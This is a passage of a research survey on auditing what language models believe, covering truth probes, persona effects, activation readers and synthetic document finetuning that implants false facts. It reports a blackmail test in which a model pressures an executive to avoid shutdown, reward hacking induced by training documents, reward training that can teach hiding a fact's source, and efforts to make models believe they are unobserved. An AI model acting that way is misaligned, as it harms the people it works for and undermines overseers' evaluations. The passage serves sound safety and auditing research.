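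Logistic regression instead finds the direction that best predicts the true and false labels. Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced, needs no labels. It takes pairs of contradictory statements and looks for a direction that gives them probabilities that sum to 1 but are not both 0.5.

### What else the direction might track

The direction might track truth, but it might also track how likely a sentence is as text, or how well it agrees with the context. A probe could give "the patient is allergic to penicillin" a high reading because the model believes the patient is allergic, or only because charts often contain such sentences or an earlier line contained the same claim.

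Levinstein and Herrmann, who had found that probes did about as well as guessing on negated sentences, also trained new probes on data that included negated statements. These probes still did poorly on negated statements about a different subject. Their version of contrast-consistent search was right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time.

They had objections of principle too. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence, and most of those are also widely believed and appear in textbooks, so the probe may learn either of those properties instead. Doing without labels doesn't solve this, because "true and widely believed" is as coherent as truth. For any statement x,

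Pr(x is true and widely believed) + Pr(x is false or not widely believed) = 1.

A probe's output also may not be the model's credence. Training penalises wrong probabilities, which pushes the probe towards good ones whether or not the model itself assigns probabilities.

Later work has answered some of these concerns. Marks and Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial statements and found that probes transferred well between subjects. Moving activations along the probe's direction also made a model more likely to call a false statement true, so the direction affected the model's answers and didn't just correlate with them. But concerns about methods that don't use labels have grown. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any probe contrast-consistent search finds, an arbitrary probe scores equally well on the method's own measure.

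### Supporting, contradicting and denied premises

Most of this research tested isolated facts, but auditors need to know what happens to a reading when the surrounding information changes. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested this by placing a premise before a hypothesis and then changing the premise. The study used two 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, all now old.

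One dataset describes pictures that the model cannot see. A premise might be "Four children are playing in some water" and the hypothesis "The children are wet." The other dataset has school science questions. One question asks whether New York's shortest period of daylight is in December or June, with the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there. These premises support the answer "December" and contradict "June". The prompt labels each premise and hypothesis "correct" or "incorrect", so the researchers could deny a premise by changing one word.

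Some probes were trained on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses that followed affirmed premises. The table gives the logistic regression probes' average readings for the hypothesis on the smaller Llama 2, with each probe read at the layer where it was most accurate.

| Data and training | Support affirmed | Support denied | No premise | Contradiction denied | Contradiction affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
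| Science, without premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Science, with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Pictures, without premises | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Pictures, with premises | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

Affirmed premises shifted the probes' readings in the right direction, even for probes trained without premises. This counts against the idea that these probes track only what is widely believed, since people have no beliefs about whether the children in a picture they haven't seen are wet. The probes were also more accurate than the model's own output. On the science data, the two probes were right 93 and 96 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the model's preference between the words "correct" and "incorrect".

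The probe did worse with denied premises. Calling the description of the picture incorrect should at least remove a reason to think the children are wet, but the reading stayed at 0.81. In the version trained without premises, the reading was higher when the description was called incorrect than when it was called correct. A probe like this could give a high reading for the claim that a patient has an allergy because the chart records that the patient does *not* have one.

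### Scoring the probe's consistency

Schouten and colleagues measured these faults with four error scores. In an invented hospital case, the reading for "this patient is allergic to penicillin" is 0.30 with no chart entry and 0.75 once the chart states the allergy. The difference, 0.45, is the premise effect, and each error is expressed as a multiple of it.

- E1 replaces the premise with random characters. If the reading is 0.39, the error is 0.09 / 0.45 = 0.20.
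- E2 replaces it with an unrelated premise, such as the patient's need for reading glasses. If the reading is 0.50, the error is 0.20 / 0.45 = 0.44.
- E3 denies the premise and counts any movement in the direction that the affirmed premise caused. If the reading is 0.60, the error is 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67.
- E4 is the gap between the readings for the denied and affirmed premises, here 0.15 / 0.45 = 0.33.

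E3 and E4 test opposite expectations. A model that accepts what the context says should have an E3 of zero, because a denied premise gives it no support for the hypothesis. A model that ignores the labels and evaluates each premise independently should have an E4 of zero. No model can score zero on both, and the best possible sum is 1. Another score counts premise effects that go in the wrong direction.

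The same four probes had these average errors:

| Data and training | E1, random characters | E2, unrelated premise | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, without premises | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| Science, with premises | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Pictures, without premises | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| Pictures, with premises | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.28 |

Errors near 1 in the first two columns mean that irrelevant text moved the reading about as far as the relevant premise did. Training with premises roughly halved the effect of random characters, but an unrelated premise still had 58 to 72 per cent of the effect of a relevant one. These scores measure the size of a shift, not its direction, so the shifts may partly cancel out over many patients. An auditor studying one patient can't rely on this. The larger Llama 2 was not consistently better.

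For the science questions, E3 was low, so the probes' readings mostly followed what the prompt said about which premises were correct. For the pictures, the probe trained with premises had a high E3 and a low E4. This more likely reflects a reaction to the mention of children and water than the model's own judgement of the premises, because the model was not given the pictures. Instruction tuning made the readings from OLMo's later layers depend more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise.

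Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was better than chance but unaffected by the premises. An auditor therefore has to get the model's belief from before it read the chart from a separate run without the correction, not from another layer of the same run. The auditor should also train the probe on statements in context, and test it with an unrelated line and a denied version of the correction.

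### Changing how the model represents a premise

The researchers then kept the text the same and changed the activations. In the larger Llama 2, they moved the representation of an affirmed science premise towards "false", at layers 8 to 14, by the average distance between true and false statements. They applied the same probe to the hypothesis afterwards.

Readings for supported hypotheses fell by at most about ten percentage points, and readings for contradicted hypotheses rose. If attention had merely copied the altered activation forward, both sets of readings would have moved towards "false". The model therefore seems to have used its representation of the premise to judge the hypothesis, as Herrmann and Levinstein's "use" standard requires.

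However, the effect was modest. The direction from logistic regression, the most accurate probe, had less influence than the directions from two other methods, so the best direction for reading a judgement may not be the best one for changing it. The experiment also measured only the probe's reading of the hypothesis, so it does not show whether the model's answers would also have changed.

### What a persona says and what the model treats as true

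Auditors sometimes change a model's information by giving it a role, such as a doctor who has seen the allergy note. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether a role changes more than what a model says. The study used 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Athenian chronicler, with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B.

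For each persona, they wrote 120 "era-believed" statements, which are false but would have been accepted by the person. One of Darwin's is "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." They also wrote 120 "era-false" statements on similar topics, which are false by the standards of both the person's era and today. A probe that tracks present-day truth should score the two groups alike, so any difference that appears when the persona is used is probably due to the persona.

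The researchers induced personas in four ways and added a fifth condition for comparison:

- a system prompt that describes the character
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, which never give the name
- persona fine-tuning on 300 answers in the character's voice
- character training, which teaches the model to prefer answers that follow a written account of the character's outlook, then trains it on self-descriptions in character
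- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers, here bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects

Prompting almost completely changed what the models said, and Llama answered every question about its identity in character. But prompting did not raise the probe's scores for the persona's false beliefs to the level of truths. At layer 30, the system prompt lowered the scores of every kind of statement. Scores for the era-believed claims fell least, by 0.91, compared with 1.88 for era-false claims and 2.38 for simple truths.

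Some of that shielding had little to do with the persona. With 32 facts about the right character, Llama's era-believed scores gained 0.88 relative to the era-false ones. Facts from other people's lives produced a gain of 0.67, and encyclopedia entries produced about 0.35. As in Schouten and colleagues' tests, text that should have made little difference changed the probe's scores. In Qwen, only facts about the right character produced a gain.

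To measure the effect of training, Sturgeon and colleagues used a scale on which the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also tested behaviour. In one test, they presented a false claim as the model's own statement and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama.

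| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Qwen's probe shifts came in the same order, at 0.04, 0.09 and 0.15. The last row of the table uses different claims from the other rows. Its probe figure covers statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while its behavioural figures cover 390 false statements on 13 subjects.

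The figure for character training needs careful interpretation. The paper elsewhere gives a gain of 0.12 over era-false statements at layer 30, but a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on chat-formatted text at layers 24 to 30. At layer 56, where the probe worked on chats, the gain was 0.20. After character training, the models also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often, so the change was probably real.

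Training can also change the truth direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for identical to 0 for unrelated. It was about 0.58 between the truth directions before and after emergent misalignment, so the researchers trained a new probe for each retrained model. An auditor who relied on the old probe could mistake a change in how the model represents truth for a change in what it believes, including when checking whether the model accepts a fact that researchers have trained into it.

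### Why a role is a poor way to supply a fact

A persona's assertion is not evidence of belief, mainly because the role alone can explain it. After persona fine-tuning, Llama defended 64.9 per cent of the claims that were true both then and now, but only 14.2 per cent of the persona's mistakes. It often withdrew a mistake while staying in character. Likewise, an assistant told to play a doctor who knows about the allergy may say that the patient is allergic, then withdraw the claim when first challenged.

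But a role prompt can sometimes change a belief, as Cooney and colleagues warned. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have this effect. After they gave it the role-play prompts from the MASK benchmark, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again when told to stop role-playing and describe itself. They suspect that models adopt plausible descriptions of their situation as beliefs and treat implausible ones as fiction.

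This is another reason to supply the fact as an ordinary chart entry. If the hospital uses the assistant in that role, the auditor can challenge the assistant's claim, ask for a decision that depends on it, and compare the probe's readings with and without the entry.

### Newer ways to read activations

A truth probe gives one number for a statement the auditor has chosen. Newer methods produce words, so they might reveal a belief the auditor hadn't thought to test.

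*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers copy the model under study and train the copy, called the oracle, on examples that pair activations with a question and a written answer. They then save activations while the original model reads a text and insert them at reserved places in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question in ordinary English. The oracle does not receive the text itself. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. They also reversed the two options, in case the oracle favoured whichever came last.

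An oracle for the hospital assistant could answer "Does the model believe the patient is allergic to penicillin?" A "yes" would be hard to interpret, because the activations may carry the words of the chart whether or not the assistant relies on them. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the oracles' developers warned that oracles often answer even when confidence is low, and another group found about half of the free-text answers in its safety tests too generic to check. Sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree reduces the errors. A "no" isn't decisive either, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an activation can contain a concept that the oracle fails to put into words.

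Natural-language autoencoders describe a model's activations in English without needing a question. They were introduced at Anthropic by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and a reconstructor uses only that description to produce an activation. The two are trained together to bring this activation close to the original. A penalty discourages private codes that the reconstructor could use but people couldn't read (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions indicate that Claude Opus 4.6 had planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit".

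The system is rewarded for recovering the activation, which does not require every claim in the description to be true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training made descriptions more useful for predicting what a model would do, but also added more unsupported details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well a stand-in for such a system could recognise the true account of an activation. The stand-in ranked the true account above accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the true account above fluent versions of the same account with one to four false claims in only 56 to 64 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50.

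A description can also succeed by quoting the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a variant that copied 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. Its other scores did not suffer, so the researchers don't consider this a major problem at present. It could be a major problem for an audit, because a description that repeats "allergic to penicillin" from the chart is not evidence that the assistant accepted that claim.

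The Jacobian lens relies on the model's own arithmetic instead of a second model's description. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each output of a calculation changes as each input changes. For a language model, it can link the activations at one layer to the output, and so be used to estimate which words an activation makes more likely. The result is a list of words, not a proposition, so "penicillin" and "allergy" might appear both for a patient who has the allergy and for one whose doctor has just ruled it out. This is Chalmers's worry about finding concepts without finding the model's attitude towards them.

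Researchers have begun to test whether such tools help people predict what a model will do. Some researchers also change a model's activations to make it believe that nobody is testing it.

### Harmless falsehoods

A probe can also react to the kind of text it is run on. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran two existing deception probes on honest answers that resembled deception. In these answers, the model was openly sarcastic, played a game called "Wrong Answers Only", recited an actor's line, translated someone else's lie, or played a character who knew little.

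Both probes wrongly flagged 87 to 100 per cent of the sarcastic answers, the wrong answers given in the game and the recited lines. They did better on translations, paraphrases and an alien visitor to Earth, wrongly flagging less than 36 per cent. For a medieval peasant, one probe flagged 96 per cent of the answers and the other flagged 4 per cent.

These were deception probes, which should react to an intent to mislead. A truth probe should give a low reading to a false statement made in a game, so the same result would not be a fault in a truth probe. An audit could go wrong by treating that reading as proof of a lie. Gupta and colleagues also say that their results may not apply to other probes or models.

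### No known beliefs to test against

People test thermometers against known temperatures, but Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers have no comparable set of known beliefs and intentions for language models. Tests like MASK assume that a model believes the same thing under pressure as in a neutral conversation, and the Qwen experiment suggests that this can be wrong. If the prompt changed the belief, a researcher would mislabel an honest answer as a lie and count it as an error when the probe didn't flag it.

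They compare this with research on animals. An observer who knows that a dog wants food can often infer from its behaviour where it believes the food is. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain. A plain conversation may also include no separate action to check against the model's words. They think agents, which run programs and use other tools, may be easier to study.

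A model might also contain nothing consistent for a probe to find. Smith and colleagues imagine a program that stores a ready-made answer to every possible question. An observer might predict its behaviour well by attributing beliefs to it, but no pattern in the stored answers would mark the false ones. Real models don't work this way, and the experiments on truth directions suggest that they have some shared structure. But a probe's failure to find anything doesn't prove that a model has no belief.

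Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track coherence or likelihood, but argue that probes and behaviour support each other. Within a persona, the model was more likely to defend statements with higher probe scores when challenged. It defended about 7 per cent of statements scoring one standard deviation below the mean and 27 per cent of those scoring one standard deviation above it. The correlation was only 0.21, so the support is weak. They also trained a probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements, and its direction was almost unrelated to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. This makes it unlikely that the truth probe was just tracking what the character would say.

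Another reply is that auditors can use a probe to look only for statements that the model itself takes to be false, without having to establish an intent to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this promising, since an auditor could question a model after each task and run the detector on its replies. This still requires knowing what the model believes, so it reduces the problem without solving it. They also accept that a probe trained on simple cases might work on harder ones, but object that nobody can yet check whether it does.

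Gupta and colleagues also consider an argument from caution. If a hidden false belief or bad aim could do great harm, waiting for conclusive evidence may be more dangerous than acting on a doubtful reading. They agree that weak evidence can justify monitoring and further investigation, as long as nobody describes it as settled. By that standard, a hospital could hold back an assistant if its probe reading for the allergy did not change after the correction, but a changed reading would not be enough to clear the assistant for use.

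## Training the changed fact into the model

A model can follow a fact in its prompt without believing it, and its activations don't always reveal the difference. An auditor who can retrain the model can instead change its parameters so that the fact becomes part of its general knowledge. The model then has no chart entry or system prompt to attribute the fact to.

Training the changed fact into the model makes little sense for one patient's allergy, which the hospital assistant should know only from the chart. It works better for general facts, such as the invented painkiller's slow damage to the kidneys. An auditor may want to know how the assistant would prescribe the painkiller if the medical literature had reported the damage for years, and retraining simulates that more closely than adding a line to the prompt. Auditors could also try to train a model to believe something about its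 own circumstances, such as that nobody is testing it.

### From one fact to 40,000 documents

The main method is synthetic document finetuning, which means further training on generated documents that treat a chosen fact as true. Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, reports in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* that it has used the method a good deal. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, followed these steps:

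1. They wrote a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world in which the fact is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. A language model listed kinds of document that might appear in that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, and then thought of specific documents of each kind.
3. It wrote the documents, criticised them and revised them.
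4. The researchers put a short marker at the start of each document and added an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. They trained the model to predict all this text, as in pre-training, but adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

Each fact usually took 40,000 generated documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model. Because the model isn't trained to produce the marker, it learns to bring up the fact after seeing the marker and not in every text.

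The universe context matters because one changed fact leaves many others open. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, a year on Earth might or might not have a different length. For the painkiller, the auditor must decide whether doctors abandoned it or kept it with a yearly kidney test. Two auditors could therefore train in the same fact and produce assistants that prescribe differently.

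The documents also have to be varied. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model only on paraphrases of the universe context, it did about as well on direct questions but much worse when it had to use the fact indirectly.

### How deep the new belief goes

Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false facts of four kinds, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, which is now an old model.

| Kind of fact | Example |
|---|---|
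| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The researchers compared document training with two alternatives. For the first, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and kept the most effective one. The second was AlphaEdit, which edits the model's parameters directly. It changes part of the network so that the activation representing a subject, such as the right temperature for baking cakes, leads to 450°F instead of 350°F. AlphaEdit works on single sentences, so they split each universe context into many small edits.

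The first measure of depth was *generality*. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompting and document training both did well on these tests except on egregious facts, while AlphaEdit did poorly. After document training, the false belief also appeared in answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

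Prompting and document training differed on the second measure, *robustness*. The researchers told each model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text based on the false fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns of conversation. Prompted models often gave up the fact. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, and often tried to persuade Claude with details from the universe context. More reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, trained on six of the facts, changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

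For the third measure, *internal representation*, the researchers first used ordinary truth probes. These usually classed the new claim as true and the old one as false after either prompting or document training, so the results did not distinguish a fact the model followed from one it would defend. For a stricter test, the researchers trained 20 false facts and 20 true ones into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that needed no training. They then looked for any direction in the activations that separated true from false across 59 of these subjects, and tested it on the remaining one. These probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all the document-trained ones about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

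This result shows that most of these beliefs were not stored exactly like ordinary knowledge, but it does not prove that the model disbelieved what it was trained on. The synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probes may have picked up that difference.

### Facts that contradict basic knowledge

Document training was least reliable for egregiously false facts. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so the model at best partly believed the law.

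An auditor can partly predict how well the training will work. Slocum and colleagues found that, on most of their measures, nearly 60 per cent of the variation in training success was accounted for by how probable the model found the false answer to multiple-choice questions before training. The model's own rating of the fact's plausibility was a much weaker predictor. A true correction should usually be easier to train in than an egregious falsehood, although it might also be difficult if the model firmly holds a false belief.

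### A belief that argument doesn't move

Resistance to challenge is evidence that the model isn't just following an instruction, but a faithful belief should also yield to good evidence, such as a large and careful study that found no kidney damage. The auditor would need to compare the trained assistant's response to such a study with the untrained assistant's response to similar evidence against a true fact it has learned equally well.

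Training on documents seems to work differently from ordinary persuasion. Slocum and colleagues found that it made almost no difference whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none, whereas models reading evidence in a prompt had been more confident when the evidence came from a reputable source. Even a notice at the top of every document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, weakened only the egregious beliefs. When asked directly, the model could tell that such documents were untrustworthy.

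An instruction to pretend did stop the belief from forming. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which they used the system prompt to tell it that the facts were false but that it must act as if they were true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer held the belief. They suspect that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. If so, a model that privately treated its training documents as a role-playing exercise might keep its old beliefs.

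### One model for any fact

Document training needs a new run for every fact, which limits how many facts an auditor can try. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed inside a special tag in its system prompt. They put tagged facts before documents that treated them as true, and trained the model to predict only the documents. Some of the facts were true, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign that a fact was false. Other examples had no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, to teach the model to behave normally without a relevant tagged fact.

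They mostly used Qwen3-8B and counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or system prompt, even in its reasoning. On simple questions about facts the model had not seen in training, the belief rate was 0.09 before training. It was 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000, a gain of about 0.1 for each tenfold increase in training facts.

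The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made the test easier. On claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the tagged fact about 90 per cent of the time, but at most 20 per cent of the time without citing the prompt. It had therefore learned, in large part, to follow the tag openly.

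Sutradhar and Roger also trained 25 separate models on one fact each. The tag-trained model nearly matched these models on questions about consequences and rough numerical estimates, except when the facts were events after the training cutoff. It tended to cite the prompt as its source for those events, since it had no other knowledge of them. Such events were among the easiest facts to implant with a separate training run.

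The model was also weaker when a user pushed back. The user first asked whether the model was sure, then claimed that authoritative references contradicted the fact. Across 80 facts, the tag-trained model still asserted the fact after both challenges in 47 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the original model. Models trained separately on each fact did better on this kind of test. Some backing down is reasonable, because the claim about authoritative references is evidence, though the question "Are you sure?" is hardly any.

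### Looking for signs of disbelief

To check whether the model internally treated the fact as false, Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an activation makes more likely. They took the lens's top ten words as the model finished reading the tag and counted those that suggested falsehood, such as "wrong" or "mistaken". The table gives the average count across the model's middle layers.

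| Model and fact | Words suggesting falsehood |
|---|---|
| Original model, false fact | 0.534 |
| Original model, true fact | 0.007 |
| Separately trained model, its own false fact | 0.006 |
| Separately trained model, another false fact | 0.324 |
| Tag-trained model, false fact | 0.013 |
| Tag-trained model, true fact | 0.010 |

The tag-trained model responded almost identically to false and true facts. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same result, so the signal had not just moved to where the old lens couldn't detect it.

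However, training had also made the model less sensitive to falsehood in general. When the researchers put false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the count was 1.74 for the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained ones. The readings also had almost no correlation (0.03) with which facts the tag-trained model would defend when challenged. The lens readings are therefore better evidence that the model wasn't flagging the fact as false than that it believed the fact.

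### A first trial in an audit

Sutradhar and Roger then tried the method in a test of misconduct. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from its inbox that an executive named Kyle plans to shut it down at five o'clock, and that Kyle is having an affair. The test measures how often the model uses the affair to pressure Kyle.

One experiment tested whether Qwen3.6-27B would behave differently if it believed the scenario was real. The model had been through tag training and a further stage that rewarded it for acting on tagged facts without citing them. It used blackmail in 13 of 120 runs with no added fact, 8 with the tagged fact that the mailbox was live, 13 with the same text elsewhere in the system prompt, and 20 with it in the user's message. The differences were too small and inconsistent to show that the tag helped.

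This was not a very demanding test, because the model rarely mentioned that it might be being tested, doing so in 5 of 120 runs without the fact and in 3 with it. Small models often seem to take such scenarios at face value, so an implanted belief can change little. The method might have more effect on models that recognise tests easily, but those models may also be harder to convince. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that their model believed facts about its own situation, because they measured only its behaviour there.

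### Rewarding the appearance of belief

The extra reward stage illustrates a general problem with training a model on the same test used to evaluate it. After tag training, the smaller model still sometimes wrote that "the provided facts" supported its answer. Sutradhar and Roger therefore used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and rewarded the model only when it acted on the fact and never named the prompt as its source. This was also their main test of belief, so a model could earn a perfect score by learning not to mention where the fact came from.

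One version of the training produced a belief rate of 1.0 by making the model write almost no reasoning, so it had nowhere to mention the prompt. The researchers rejected that version and added ordinary tasks to preserve normal reasoning. They also tested the final model on kinds of questions they had not rewarded in training.

Two results suggest that the reward did more than hide the source. The model held on to facts in 55 per cent of the challenge conversations, up from 47 per cent. It was also less likely to defend facts for which the lens showed more words suggesting falsehood, though this correlation was only moderate (−0.37). Sutradhar and Roger accept that the reward makes their behavioural results harder to trust.

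Slocum and colleagues faced a milder version of the problem. They refined their procedure by repeatedly testing it on Llama 3 70B, which then had the highest scores for false belief. They could not tell whether false beliefs were easier to train into this model than into others or whether they had fitted the procedure to it. An auditor could guard against this by holding back some belief tests until training is complete.

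### Damage to the sense of what is real

Training a model on documents that confidently describe things that don't exist may make it more willing to believe in other things that don't exist. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether names were real or fictional and measured the probability the models gave to "real". They paired each invented name, such as the mineral orrenite or the Ondari River, with a real name of the same kind. The last column is the average probability for real names minus the average for invented ones, so a perfect score is 1.

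| Model | Real names | Invented names | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Tag-trained | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The models trained on a single false fact put the chance that an unfamiliar name was real at about one in three. They still recognised famous fictions such as Hogwarts fairly well. This could be serious for the hospital, because an assistant trained to believe in the painkiller's side effect might also become more willing to accept a drug name that a user had made up, and the auditor could wrongly attribute this change to the belief about kidneys.

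Training a changed fact into a model can have wider effects, some of them desirable. For example, a model that believes astronomers found a new planet in 2025 should also expect new astronomy textbooks in 2026, and *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* examines whether a model trained to believe in the discovery does so. Other effects have little to do with the fact. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training models on liberal or conservative conversations had weaker effects on more distant subjects, but still affected results on a separate test of gender bias.

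Training documents can change how a model behaves as well as what it believes. In the preliminary work *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how its tasks are scored. The documents contained no demonstrations of this behavior, but they could make it more or less frequent, depending on their content. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes using similar training deliberately to shape the character of Gemini 3 Flash. An auditor writing documents about the painkiller should therefore avoid praising cautious AI systems or describing careless ones, because this could change the assistant's behavior along with its knowledge.

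### Traces of narrow training

Training a model on thousands of documents about one subject can also leave traces of that subject in its activations when it reads unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran original and retrained models on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens. When they added this difference to the retrained models' activations, the models wrote text that resembled their retraining data. One model retrained on false baking advice answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with instructions for a cake.

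The study covered 33 retrained models, 20 of them trained on synthetic documents. An AI investigator that could see these differences identified the broad subject of the training for 91 per cent of the models after at most five questions. Without them, it identified the subject for only 39 per cent after up to 50 questions. Broad training, such as the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, left few or no such traces.

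The assistant might mention kidneys more often, even when the danger is irrelevant to the case, because the subject is unusually prominent in its activations. Slocum and colleagues saw similar behavior in a model trained on a false account of the drug Relyvrio. The model brought up the drug when asked how regulators generally assess treatments for rare diseases. Their models also often revealed the implanted fact when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs. A model that noticed this about itself might suspect an experiment, although simply teaching models about document training did not weaken their false beliefs.

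Mixing ordinary web pages into the synthetic training documents helps remove the traces that training leaves. When Minder and colleagues used equal numbers of each, their investigator could no longer reliably identify the subject of the training. But the mixing sometimes weakened the trained belief, most clearly in a small Llama model. An auditor has to test for both the traces and the belief, because removing the traces may also remove the belief.

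### Whether it is still the same model

Retraining changes the model's parameters, but that alone is not a good reason to reject the result in an audit of the original model. A model that had learned about the painkiller in pre-training would also have had different parameters, so requiring the same ones would make the question impossible to answer. Retraining must instead preserve everything that the new fact gives no reason to change, including the model's aims, skills and other beliefs.

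There is some evidence that training can change a belief without changing much else in the model. Tag training barely changed scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, and Slocum and colleagues could implant beliefs with very small changes to the parameters if they trained for longer. As a control, an auditor can also train a second copy of the model on the same number of documents about an unrelated drug. If only the first copy prescribes the painkiller more cautiously, the new belief explains that caution better than the general effects of training do. The tag-trained model allows an even closer comparison, because its parameters are the same with the fact and without it.

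The blackmail test gives the best reason for doubt. The original Qwen3.6-27B used blackmail in 121 of 240 runs (50 per cent). After tag training and the reward stage, it did so in 33 of 240 (14 per cent). An auditor who compared the original model with one that had been retrained this way and also taught a new fact could easily mistake this drop for an effect of the fact.

A control would prevent that mistake, but it would not undo the changes that retraining made to the model. If an added fact lowered the retrained model's rate from 14 to 7 per cent, it might lower the original's rate by the same seven points, to 43 per cent, or by half, to 25 per cent. It might also have no effect on the original, and the experiment can't show which is true. The auditor can be more confident when the control copy behaves much like the original, because the training itself has changed little that matters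 to the question. When the two differ as much as they did here, the result is mainly about the retrained model.

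## Predicting the changed answer without running the test

An auditor can also ask the model what it would do if its information were different, without changing the model or the information. In the hospital, the question might be, "If this patient were allergic to penicillin, would you still recommend amoxicillin?" The assistant would almost certainly say no, but that prediction could be wrong, because the question draws attention to the allergy, while a real chart may bury it among dozens of other entries. To find out what the assistant would do, the auditor has to add the allergy to the chart and see whether it still recommends amoxicillin.

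Running the test is better than predicting its result whenever the test is possible. Predictions matter when it isn't, but researchers can only check how accurate predictions are on tests that somebody can run.

### Asking a model what it would do

Early experiments were fairly encouraging. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Rudolf Laine and colleagues found several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, somewhat good at predicting their own outputs. In 2024, according to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Felix Binder and colleagues defined introspection as a model's ability to predict its own outputs better than an equally informed outside model can. Their fine-tuned models had this advantage, which the team took as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. Other researchers replied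 that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and that every model resembles itself most.

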